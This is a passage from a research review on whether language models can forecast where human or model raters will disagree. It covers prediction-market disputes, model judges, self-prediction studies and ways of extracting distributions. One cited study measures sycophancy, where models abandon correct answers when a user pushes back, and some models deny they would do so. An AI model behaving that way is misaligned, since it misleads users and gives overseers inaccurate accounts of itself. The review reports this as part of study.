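However, the simulated raters had other advantages. They judged the same 20 controversies as the people did, while the models giving direct ratings had to guess what sort of case would come up. A policy might divide people in many situations but in few of those 20. The simulated raters also supplied 1,200 answers per policy instead of three, and averaging more answers reduces noise. GPT-5.2 gave its direct ratings with reasoning turned off and could reply only with a single digit, so it could not write out the scenarios it was instructed to imagine.

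The direct forecast and the human score also measured slightly different things. The prompt was about policies with several defensible readings and excluded disagreement caused by confusion, while DELTA also counts indecision. A model could correctly predict that few people would take opposite sides over a "commitment to truth" and still be marked wrong because many people gave both questions the same answer.

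Prompt wording could matter too, since Dong and colleagues used only one prompt for each type of direct rating. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the format of a question about legal interpretation could completely change a model's conclusion.

A better test of the explanation would be to show a model one policy and one case at a time and ask what share of people would say the policy permits the case. If those forecasts were much better than the direct ratings, concrete cases would be responsible for the benefit. Otherwise, the benefit would have to come from the separate viewpoints or the larger number of answers.

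Ni and colleagues' hate-speech experiment comes close to this test. Their prompts contained both the guidelines and a specific post, yet the average variance correlation was only 0.37, so a concrete case is evidently not enough to make a direct forecast accurate. Abstraction also can't explain weak forecasts on the other benchmarks, where the prompts always included a particular text.

### Disputes over prediction-market contracts

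Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi provide evidence from real disputes. People trade contracts whose value depends on whether an event happens, and written rules specify how the platform will decide. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders argued over whether this was a suit.

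In *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal tested whether a contract's wording could predict disputes. With Claude's help, they wrote a rubric of ten flaws, including failure to identify an entity precisely. A famous example is an 1863 contract for cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship *Peerless*, when two ships of that name were making the voyage. GPT-4.1 scored 10,000 contracts from 0 to 3 on each flaw. Hall and Paschal then trained a statistical model on past disputes to turn the ten scores into a predicted risk of dispute.

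The predictions had an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.75, meaning that the model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen disputed contract than to a randomly chosen undisputed one about 75% of the time. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5. The flaws that best predicted disputes were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which entity counts, and no identified source for settling the outcome.

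GPT-4.1 read only the rules, and its ratings of their clarity still helped to predict real conflicts. This is evidence that a model need not work through cases to find disputes. But the rubric was not a direct forecast, because the statistical model was fitted to past disputes to determine which flaws mattered. Hall and Paschal acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may already have had information about some of the disputes, and that events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write clear rules for.

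A model trained on past disputes can predict disputes without ratings from a language model. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) predicted disputes on Polymarket with an AUC of 0.78, using information available when a contract was listed, such as its topic, wording and named source. When they compared similar contracts, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for those without an identifiable source as for those settled by an automatic data feed.

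A score with an AUC of this size can't reliably pick out individual disputes when they are rare. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that traders had formally disputed only 0.31% of contracts, or 310 in every 100,000. If the scores of disputed and undisputed contracts followed normal distributions with equal spread, a score with an AUC of 0.75 would place roughly 115 of those 310 among the 10,000 contracts it rated riskiest. Almost 99% of those 10,000 would be false alarms. The score could still help a platform decide which contracts to check before listing, if checks are cheap.

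Disputes are also an imperfect measure of disagreement among readers. On Polymarket, a single trader can start a dispute by challenging a proposed outcome, and traders have more reason to do this when more money is at stake. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, the 0.31% of contracts that traders disputed accounted for 8.6% of trading volume. A model might therefore predict some disputes just by recognising topics that attract a lot of money.

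Wen and colleagues tried direct prompting on contracts from the same platform. They showed four models each contract's rules and dates, along with twelve example contracts, and asked whether traders would dispute the contract. Half of the 1,098 test contracts had been disputed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 54%, Qwen-Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%.

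Claude had the best of these results, and its accuracy slightly understates its performance because it predicted a dispute for only about a quarter of the contracts. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, its answers correspond to an AUC of about 0.62, which is better than chance but worse than the trained models.

GPT-4o's accuracy is too far below 50% to be bad luck. It predicted disputes for 46% of the undisputed contracts and only 26% of the disputed ones, so reversing its answers would have given 60% accuracy, better than Claude. One possible reason is that GPT-4o took careful drafting, such as clauses about edge cases, as a sign that a dispute was unlikely. Mahrous and Di Pietro found a pattern consistent with creators adding such clauses when they expect disputes, so a model that read them this way would often be wrong.

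Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from outside events, such as conflicting news reports, and that the wording of the rules does little to predict them. The trained models' results suggest that contracts contain more information than the prompted models used. Models may be able to identify particular flaws but not which ones lead to disputes, and training on past disputes would provide that information. Hall and Paschal could test this by summing GPT-4.1's ten scores, without any training, and measuring how well the total ranks the contracts.

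## Tests of whether models can predict disagreement among model raters

Developers often use models instead of people to rate text, and model raters disagree too. Researchers have measured this disagreement many times but have hardly tested whether models can predict it. A model might seem well placed to do so, because the raters are systems much like itself.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the Princeton experiment in which models lacked consensus on most test scenarios for 20 of 56 rules. The researchers took the rules from Claude's constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic wrote to guide its models, and reworded each principle as a requirement, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters then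 judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models lacked consensus on more than 85% of the conversations.

This standard of agreement is strict, because one dissenter out of five breaks it. If each model departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, independently of the others, all five would agree only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). Some rules caused far more disagreement than others, which matters more for forecasting, because a forecaster could have some success just by recognising those rules. He et al. also took the five most disputed rules and told all the models to interpret them in the same way, for example narrowly, which usually reduced the disagreement. Some of the splits therefore come from habits of interpretation, which a forecaster could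 in principle learn.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The questions forced a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. Each model received the whole document and labelled each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two of them gave the same label about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the principles.

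Raw agreement can mislead, because raters who use one label nearly all the time will often agree by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns of this problem for models that rate safety. Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Here A is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and C is the share that would agree if raters assigned labels at random in the proportions they used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the three judges, kappa was 0.42 and A was about 0.70, so C must have been about 0.48. The judges' agreement therefore exceeded chance by about 0.22 out of a possible 0.52.

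In both experiments, the models gave their own judgments, and the researchers compared these to measure disagreement. The researchers did not ask any model to predict where the others would differ.

### Variation within a model and between models

Dong and colleagues distinguish indecision within raters from disagreement between them, and this distinction applies to models too. A model's "own" disagreement can mean variation between its repeated answers, or differences between its answers and those of other models.

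Models can differ greatly from one another even when each is consistent with itself. *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) had nine model judges score 120 items three times each. Agreement between judges was near chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04 (like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). Yet a classifier given only the scores identified the judge 77% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

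Asking one of these judges the same question repeatedly would therefore reveal little about whether the other eight agreed with it. Predicting their agreement would require knowing their habits. Those habits are stable, so someone could learn them from past scores, but it is much less clear that a model already knows them.

### Forecasts of a model's own behaviour

Three studies from 2026 tested whether models can predict their own behavior. None tested whether models can predict disagreement within a panel, but a model that cannot predict its own answers, or cannot tell its own tendencies from those of other models, is unlikely to know which panel members will dissent.

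*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' forecasts with their measured behaviour on nine tests. The study used six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and ran the frontier models both with and without reasoning. In the sycophancy test, a user pushed back after a model answered a question correctly, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned the right answer in each of many subjects. The model also had to forecast that rate for each subject. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the forecasts with the measured rates, then averaged the correlations over models and tests.

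| Forecast of a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing its rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts for themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
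| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but models did just as well when the prompt asked about AI agents in general as when it asked about the model itself. Their forecasts for themselves also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). So when models are asked about themselves, they seem mostly to describe how AI systems behave.

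Self-reports did much worse than a forecast from other models' behaviour, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because that forecast's score of 0.53 relies on real measurements that a forecaster would not usually have. The 0.35 for other models' forecasts may also be partly due to averaging, which removes noise from individual answers. Still, if models had much special knowledge of themselves, it should have appeared in the comparison with AI agents in general, which has neither problem.

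The lowest score may understate how well models can make predictions about rating tasks. On some tests of undesirable behaviour, models denied that they would misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to the user 0% of the time in every subject, and Blandfort and Pawar count a constant forecast as a correlation of zero. Questions about labelling a comment are less likely to trigger denials. But denial can't fully explain the low scores, because the correlation was only 0.06 on a test of how well models answer questions in different subjects, where they had no misbehaviour to admit.

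The individual tests are more informative about forecasting splits than the averages. Models mostly found the same subjects hard, so the other models' results predicted each model's own results very well (0.83). Models differed most when acting as agents that had to follow a policy during a task, and neither a model's own forecast (0.11) nor other models' behaviour (−0.09) helped much to predict what it would do. A panel of consistent raters splits only where its members behave differently, so a forecaster would have to succeed in cases like these. However, single ratings should be easier to predict than long tasks, especially as the models had seen only how each task began.

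*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes a task that comes closer to predicting variation between repeated answers. The model sees a prompt and a feature, and estimates how often the feature would appear if it answered many times. One prompt asked for code that measures how deeply parentheses are nested, and the feature was a call to a built-in function such as max(). Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability at 0.92, but only one of its five answers contained such a call. Five answers is a small sample, but if 0.92 were right, only about one in 5,000 such samples would have so few calls. The forecast implies a variance of 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.07, while the observed variance was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In its reasoning, the model had mentioned the alternative that the other four answers used, but treated it as rare.

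Zeng and colleagues chose that example to illustrate an error. Across their nine tasks, models did somewhat better than a baseline that always gives the average rate or the most common answer. Reinforcement learning on questions of this kind improved forecasts by three families of open models, but it did not consistently make a model the best forecaster of its own behaviour. A Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although models in another pairing had an advantage in predicting themselves. The study compares models' forecasts with other models' forecasts, so it does not show whether self-reports would beat a forecast based on other models' behaviour.

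Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. One of their four tasks resembles rating: the model chooses between two actions in an ethical dilemma. They ran each model ten times with written reasoning and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two actions. They then asked the model to predict, without reasoning first, what it would eventually choose. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than the answers it gave when told simply to choose without reasoning. Across the four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

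This study, too, used other models' predictions, not their behaviour, as the comparison. The choice of dilemmas may also explain part of the advantage, because Naphade and colleagues kept only those on which three model judges disagreed. On these dilemmas, a model that simply gives its own answer will usually predict itself better than another model does. This would not help it forecast a split, because it would also need to know the other models' answers.

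Models can describe the variation in their own answers more accurately if they see some of those answers first. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could summarise in words all the answers they might give to a question, and how likely each was. To score a summary, the researchers hid words in new answers and had a second model guess them, once from the summary and once from 50 real answers. A good summary leads to the same guesses as the real answers. Even strong reasoning models struggled to write such a summary directly, but their summaries were faithful when they first produced several answers and then summarised them. With this method, the model describes answers it has already given instead of forecasting them, so it still needs the extra computation that a forecast was supposed to avoid.

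### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have asked a model to forecast disagreement among copies of itself or among a named panel of models, so the view that models are bad at this rests on indirect evidence. In Dong and colleagues' test on the Australian republic, direct ratings nearly reversed the order of disagreement among simulated raters, but the prompts asked about disagreement among people. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) does something similar by training a small predictor to estimate, from one model's internal representation of an input, how consistently other models represent the same input. But this method uses a trained predictor instead of asking a model directly, and it predicts similarity between representations rather than between ratings.

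Judging from the self-prediction studies, models in a direct test could probably identify some items on which a panel would split, because they have some general knowledge of how AI systems behave. They would probably do worse at predicting which raters would dissent, since most of the evidence suggests they can't distinguish their own habits from those of other models.

The test would be easy to run with He and colleagues' materials. A model would see one rule, one conversation and the names of the five judges, and predict what share of the judges would find a violation. Its forecast should be more accurate than both a constant guess and a prediction based on the votes of two other cheap models. If those two models' disagreement better predicts how the rest of the panel will split, a team has no reason to ask for a forecast.

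### Whether models split on the items that divide people

Disagreement among models would be most useful to a labelling project if people also disagreed about the same items, because human ratings cost far more than model ratings.

Across 14 political science tasks, Nakamura and colleagues found that 13 models disagreed more on texts where the human raters also disagreed. They measured the spread of the models' labels with Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance. In the seven tasks with more reliable human labels, the average impurity was 0.08 on texts where the three human raters agreed and 0.25 on texts where they split. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.09 and 0.24.

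On the contested texts, the models were on average about as divided as an 11–2 vote among 13 models, which has a Gini impurity of 0.26. A 2–1 vote among three people scores 0.44. So although the models' spread helps to rank texts, it probably understates how divided people are. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because every text with a 2–1 vote scores 0.44, even if nearly all further raters would have sided with the majority.

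As a second check, Nakamura and colleagues gave crowd workers the ten texts from each task on which the models' ratings agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The Gini impurity of the workers' ratings, a measure of disagreement, was 0.14 higher on the texts with the least agreement among models. This comparison leaves out the texts in between, so the link between model and human disagreement would probably look weaker over a whole collection.

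Many teams use only one model, and its repeated answers are a less dependable guide to disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues had seven open models label every text ten times and counted the texts whose label changed at least once.

| Model | Label changed, where people agreed | Label changed, where people split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
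| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The difference is statistically significant only for GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen2.5 14B. For Qwen2.5 7B it is very slightly reversed. The agreement rates in the study imply that the human raters disagreed on about 28% of the texts. Flagging every text on which GPT-OSS changed its label would catch about 40% of these contested texts, and nearly 60% of the flagged texts would be contested. Doing the same with Gemma 3 27B would catch only 2% of the contested texts, because that model nearly always gives the same label each time.

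Rewording the instructions worked better for the steadier models. The researchers made 64 versions of each prompt by including or omitting each of six parts, such as the definition of the topic. Six of the seven models, including both Gemma models and Qwen2.5 7B, gave more varied answers on texts that split people. Mistral 7B gave less varied answers on those texts. Its Gini impurity across prompts was 0.17, against 0.19 for texts people agreed on, in the more reliable tasks, and 0.19 against 0.22 in the others, although both differences could be due to chance.

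Mistral is the oldest of the models and agreed with people least. When the researchers made one set of instructions clearer but more detailed, its agreement with people fell. Its variation may therefore reflect trouble following instructions more than ambiguity in the texts. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. This requires human labels, but only for a small sample.

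### Variation in a model's explanations

A model might give the same label every time but for different reasons. Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, tested whether varied reasons predict disagreement between human graders. They took 2,750 short answers by school students, each scored by two graders, and had GPT-4 write six brief explanations of how it would grade each answer. GPT-4 then grouped explanations as having the same meaning if each implied the other.

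Semantic entropy measures how widely the explanations spread over these groups:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of explanations in a group. If all six explanations mean the same thing, H is 0. If they form groups of two, two, one and one, H is 1.33.

Semantic entropy had a correlation of only 0.17 with the gap between the two graders' scores, and an AUC of only 0.60 for identifying answers with large gaps. The correlation was about 0.2 in biology and English but essentially zero in science and English language arts. This pattern is hard to reconcile with Iyer and colleagues' suggestion that the method works better in subjects that call for interpretation, since it worked better in biology than in language arts.

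Semantic entropy can be high even when graders agree. For an answer about koalas and pandas, it was 1.33, though both graders gave the same score. According to one explanation, the student had not compared the animals with pythons, and according to another, the student had mentioned diets without contrasting them. Both are reasons to mark the answer down, so they could easily lead to the same score.

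It can also be zero when graders disagree. On an answer about stretching plastics, GPT-4 kept giving the same explanation, that the student had identified the stretchiest plastic but suggested no improvements to the experiment, but the two graders gave different scores. Perhaps they agreed about what was missing but not about how many points to deduct for it, which would not show up as variation in explanations. GPT-4 is also an old model, and its average score exactly matched the first grader's only 52% of the time, so a newer model might do better.

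### When models agree and people do not

Agreement among models is weak evidence that people will agree, because models can share the same errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled why students had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models but about 0.59 between the two human raters before they discussed their differences, so the models' labels alone would have made the task seem much less contentious than it was. Kappa between the models and the final human labels was also lower, at 0.52 to 0.60, and a majority vote among the three models did no better than the best single model.

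*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports a similar pattern when people and models each choose a fifth of the sentences in a text. Where each chose 14 sentences, two readers had about 4 in common, and one pair of models had almost 9. Some of this overlap occurs because everyone tends to choose sentences in certain positions or of a certain length. After correcting for that, typical pairs of models from different companies still agreed about twice as much as pairs of readers. Using models from several companies therefore does not guarantee a range of opinions as wide as people's. Asking one model repeatedly can be worse. In *CogGym* (2026), the spread of a single model's answers was between 10% and 72% of the human spread, depending on the model.

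A panel of models can also fail to reproduce one side of a human dispute. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with 26 models on essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, one examiner gave scores of 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. The models did not split this way, and even the one closest to the harsh examiner did not give such low scores consistently. On the uncontested answers, every examiner and every model scored within the same narrow range.

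## Comparisons of stated shares, repeated sampling and token probabilities

Researchers can get a forecast of rater disagreement from a model by asking it to state the share of raters who will choose each label, asking it for one label many times and counting the answers, or reading the probability it gives to each label. These methods can produce very different forecasts from the same model for the same item, so a poor forecast does not prove that the model lacks information about how people will split.

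### One item, three forecasts

Five raters split three to two between "follows" and "contradicts" on the stadium item. This example uses their real votes but invented figures for the model.

To get stated shares, a researcher asks the model what proportion of raters will choose each label. The model's answer, such as 70% for "follows", 20% for "contradicts" and 10% for "neither", is the forecast.

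In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model for a single label, repeats the same prompt from scratch several times, and counts the answers. If the model answers "follows" ten times out of ten, the forecast is that 100% of raters will choose "follows".

A researcher can read a language model's token probabilities by labeling the options A, B and C and asking for one letter. Before answering, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose it gives A 0.90, B 0.04 and C 0.01, and spreads the other 0.05 over other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.95, gives a forecast of about 95% for A, 4% for B and 1% for C.

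| Source | Follows | Contradicts | Neither | Error on "follows" | Variance on "follows" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | | 0.24 |
| Stated shares | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Ten sampled answers | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

When a model answers immediately, sampling is mostly a noisier way of measuring its token probabilities. The results also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one makes the most likely token even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, ten answers from the model in the example would all be identical nearly 90% of the time. The two methods differ more when a model reasons first, because repeated answers can follow different lines of reasoning, while the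 token probabilities are measured after only one.

Sampling only a few answers adds error. Even if a model's answers followed the raters' 60/40 split perfectly, estimating the split from ten answers would be off by about 12 percentage points on average.

### Stated shares against sampling on rated text

Ni and colleagues compared stated shares with sampling in 120 settings, using the same datasets and the same models except the two largest, which would have cost too much to sample. They sampled ten answers per item and did not test token probabilities.

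| Measure | Settings in which stated shares did better |
|---|---|
| Variance correlation | 95.0% |
| Distribution error, random samples | 92.5% |
| Distribution error, high-disagreement items | 98.3% |
| Majority label (F1) | 28.3% |

F1 is an accuracy measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Stated shares predicted disagreement much better than sampling did, although sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

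A method can do well on one of these goals and badly on the other, because a forecast can be close to the true share and still fall on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose 60% of raters choose a label. A stated share of 0.45 is off by 0.15 and implies a variance of 0.25, close to the true 0.24, but it gets the majority wrong. If the model is sampled ten times and chooses the label every time, it gets the majority right but implies no disagreement. Sampling also works like a vote, so an occasional wrong answer does not change the result.

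But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extraction method, because the two prompts asked different questions. The sampling prompt asked how the majority of raters would label the post. A model that correctly expected a 60/40 split should give the majority label all ten times, and Ni and colleagues would then record a forecast of 100% for that label. The result is good evidence against using repeated majority guesses to find disputed items, but much weaker evidence about sampling in general. A fairer test would ask the model to answer as one randomly chosen rater.

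In an older study, stated shares were instead less accurate than repeated sampling and token probabilities. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, tested GPT-3.5 on 101 items from each of three datasets of offensive or abusive language. They asked the model for its own verdict as an expert who considers several worldviews. On posts about Brexit, the distribution error was 0.36 for stated shares and 0.12 to 0.13 for sampling and token probabilities. Sampling and token probabilities also did better on the other two datasets.

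Pavlovic and Poesio found that this advantage came mainly from items on which all the raters agreed. These made up 69% of the Brexit dataset and 86% of another, and a model that confidently gives one label will be almost exactly right on most of them. On the dataset with the most disagreement, where raters were unanimous on 42% of items, stated shares matched the amount of disagreement about as well as the other methods did, but were worse at matching the raters' actual shares. GPT-3.5 may also be unusually bad at stating shares, since it was the worst of five models in a larger comparison using opinion surveys.

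### Opinion surveys and preferences

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared stated shares, repeated sampling and token probabilities. They asked models how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country would answer survey questions. They also collected a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. Some prompts included five similar questions with the group's real answers.

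Meister and colleagues tested stated shares, token probabilities and a third method, in which the model writes 30 simulated answers in one reply, such as "ABBBA...". Unlike in repeated sampling, the model can take its earlier answers into account as it writes later ones. The scores below are average total variation distances, where lower is better. When there are two options, this distance equals the distribution error.

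| Model | Stated shares | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A forecast that gives every option the same share scored 0.363. Stated shares were more accurate than this forecast for every model, and token probabilities were less accurate for every model tested. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at stating shares but had worse token probabilities, so a researcher who used only token probabilities would have wrongly ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. The 30 simulated answers were better than their score suggests, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would score 0.115.

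Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, give a more extreme example. They asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly, with 300 airports to choose from. In 300 separate calls at a temperature of 0.2, it chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1.0, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the rest. When they asked the same model for a distribution, its answers covered 34 or 35 airports.

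This shows that repeated sampling can miss alternatives that a model readily lists. Huang and colleagues did not compare the stated distribution with real travellers' choices, so the study does not establish whether it is accurate. Llama models of different sizes gave very different distributions for the same prompts and rarely agreed on the five most likely destinations. These distributions can't all be close to the truth, which is some reason to doubt the stated distribution.

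Stated shares can also be too even. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested three open models on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion and ethics. The models' stated shares were slightly too spread out, with an average entropy of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.766 for people. Their token probabilities were far too concentrated, with an average entropy of 0.17 to 0.51.

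Forecasts that are spread evenly across the answer options can also score well by luck, as Stable Vicuna's probably did on the most divisive items. When one model was not told which country to consider, its stated shares matched Mongolia second best among the 66 countries and regions in the survey. Liu and colleagues point out that the model's training data included almost no Mongolian text, but that Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly. This match is not evidence that the model learned anything about Mongolian opinion.

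The most likely answer differed between stated shares and token probabilities on 37% of questions, but the two methods were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer or one near it on the scale. Stated shares were better at predicting the shape of the distribution, which is consistent with Ni and colleagues' different results for shares and majority labels.

### Why answer probabilities are not population shares

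Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that nobody should expect these methods to agree. Their main example is a biased coin, but the argument also applies to raters:

1. A language model first learns to imitate text. Later training rewards it for giving good individual answers.
2. When a prompt asks such a model for one label, its task is to give the best answer it can.
3. If success means matching the raters as often as possible, the best answer is always the most popular label. When 60% of raters choose "follows" and 40% choose "contradicts", always answering "follows" matches a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. Mixing the answers in the same proportions as the raters matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.
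4. An ideal model would therefore give "follows" a probability close to 1, even if it had correctly estimated that 40% of raters would disagree.

The probabilities thus describe the model's choice of answer and need not match how the population divides. When the model is instead asked what proportion of raters will choose "follows", the most accurate answer is 60%, so the same training now favours reporting the split.

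The argument explains why a model can answer "O'Hare" 300 times and still list dozens of other destinations. By the same argument, a model that always gives the same label may still be able to predict that people will disagree.

However, it describes an ideal model, and the ways real models fall short of the ideal can be informative. Nakamura and colleagues found that some models change their labels more often on texts that divide people. If models put all their probability on one label for every item, there would be no such variation to help predict disagreement. Meister and colleagues found that correcting GPT-4's token probabilities for overconfidence reduced the model's distance from survey answers from 0.550 to 0.273. Token probabilities can therefore contain useful information about a population even when the uncorrected probabilities are a poor forecast.

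Asking for a probability in words also works only if the question is about how many people hold a view, not how likely the view is to be true. Wagner and Abend cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model should answer 10% if asked how many people believe this, but close to 0% if asked how likely it is to be true. Likewise, a well-judged probability that a post is hate speech may be useless for predicting how many raters will call it that.

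### Base models and models that speak for a population

One reply is that this argument depends on the later training. A base model, which has only learned to imitate text, has not been rewarded for picking the best answer, so its probabilities might be closer to how people divide. The results of Madaan and colleagues fit this, since their base models came closer to human label shares than older models had.

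Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested how models produce answers more directly by putting the distribution in the prompt. They asked models to choose between options with given probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other, and repeated each request 200 times. Since the models did not have to know anything about people, any error came from how they produced answers.

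| Model family | Base model's distance from the target | Distance after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were better in every family, but all of them did badly on both targets with five options. Another reason for caution, from Wagner and Abend, is that text is a biased record of the world. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, people who find a comment harmless may be less likely to write about it than people who are offended, so a base model that imitated online text perfectly could still misjudge how a panel of raters would vote.

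Further training can also improve sampling. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models came closer to human behaviour when they stated a distribution, but models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), training models to sample from probabilities listed in the prompt cut their error by 86% to 92% on questions from a global opinion survey. Such training makes a model's answers follow the listed probabilities, even if those probabilities are wrong about people.

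A second reply is that a prompt can ask a model to speak for a population instead of giving its own best answer. This alone does not seem to be enough. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 simulated people, whose age, race, sex, education, income and party matched real combinations in the US population. When they asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs. Real people who share those six traits would presumably disagree more often. The combined answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 for a single direct request for the distribution.

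Richer descriptions may help more. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote several different viewpoints for each demographic group, read a model's token probabilities for each viewpoint, and averaged them. Across four models, the Jensen-Shannon distance from national opinion was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 when the prompt named only the country. When the models were asked to consider many viewpoints within one answer, the distance was 0.39 to 0.48. So token probabilities can be part of a reasonable forecast if most of the variety comes from the prompts. Wu and colleagues did not test whether asking the models to state the shares would have worked as well.

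### How much of the error comes from the method

On opinion surveys, roughly half the error comes from how the prediction is extracted from the model. In Meister and colleagues' study, switching from token probabilities to stated shares reduced the distance from human answers by 36% for GPT-3.5, 51% for Llama 3 and 58% for GPT-4. In Jang and colleagues' study, asking the model directly instead of having it simulate people reduced the distance by 52%.

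Most of the remaining error probably comes from wrong estimates of what people think, because models can state a distribution accurately when given the right numbers. When Jang and colleagues put the probabilities in the prompt, GPT-4o's stated distributions were 0.03 from the target, while its sampled answers were 0.52 away. On real survey questions, where it had to estimate the numbers itself, its stated distributions were 0.22 away.

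Newer models make better but still imperfect estimates. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, scored stated shares from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. When the prompt told models to answer as a member of the country's population, GPT-5 scored 0.91 for Germany and 0.90 for China, compared with 0.87 and 0.82 for GPT-4.

For rated text, the division is less certain because Ni and colleagues' sampling prompt asked for the majority label. But their main benchmark scores come from stated shares, so the choice of method can't explain the low scores unless an untested way of asking would do much better.

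Some of the remaining error may arise because the task is hard for people too. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how different groups of Americans had answered the same survey and book questions. On average, the workers' estimates were 0.250 away from the real answers, and GPT-4's stated shares were 0.204 away.

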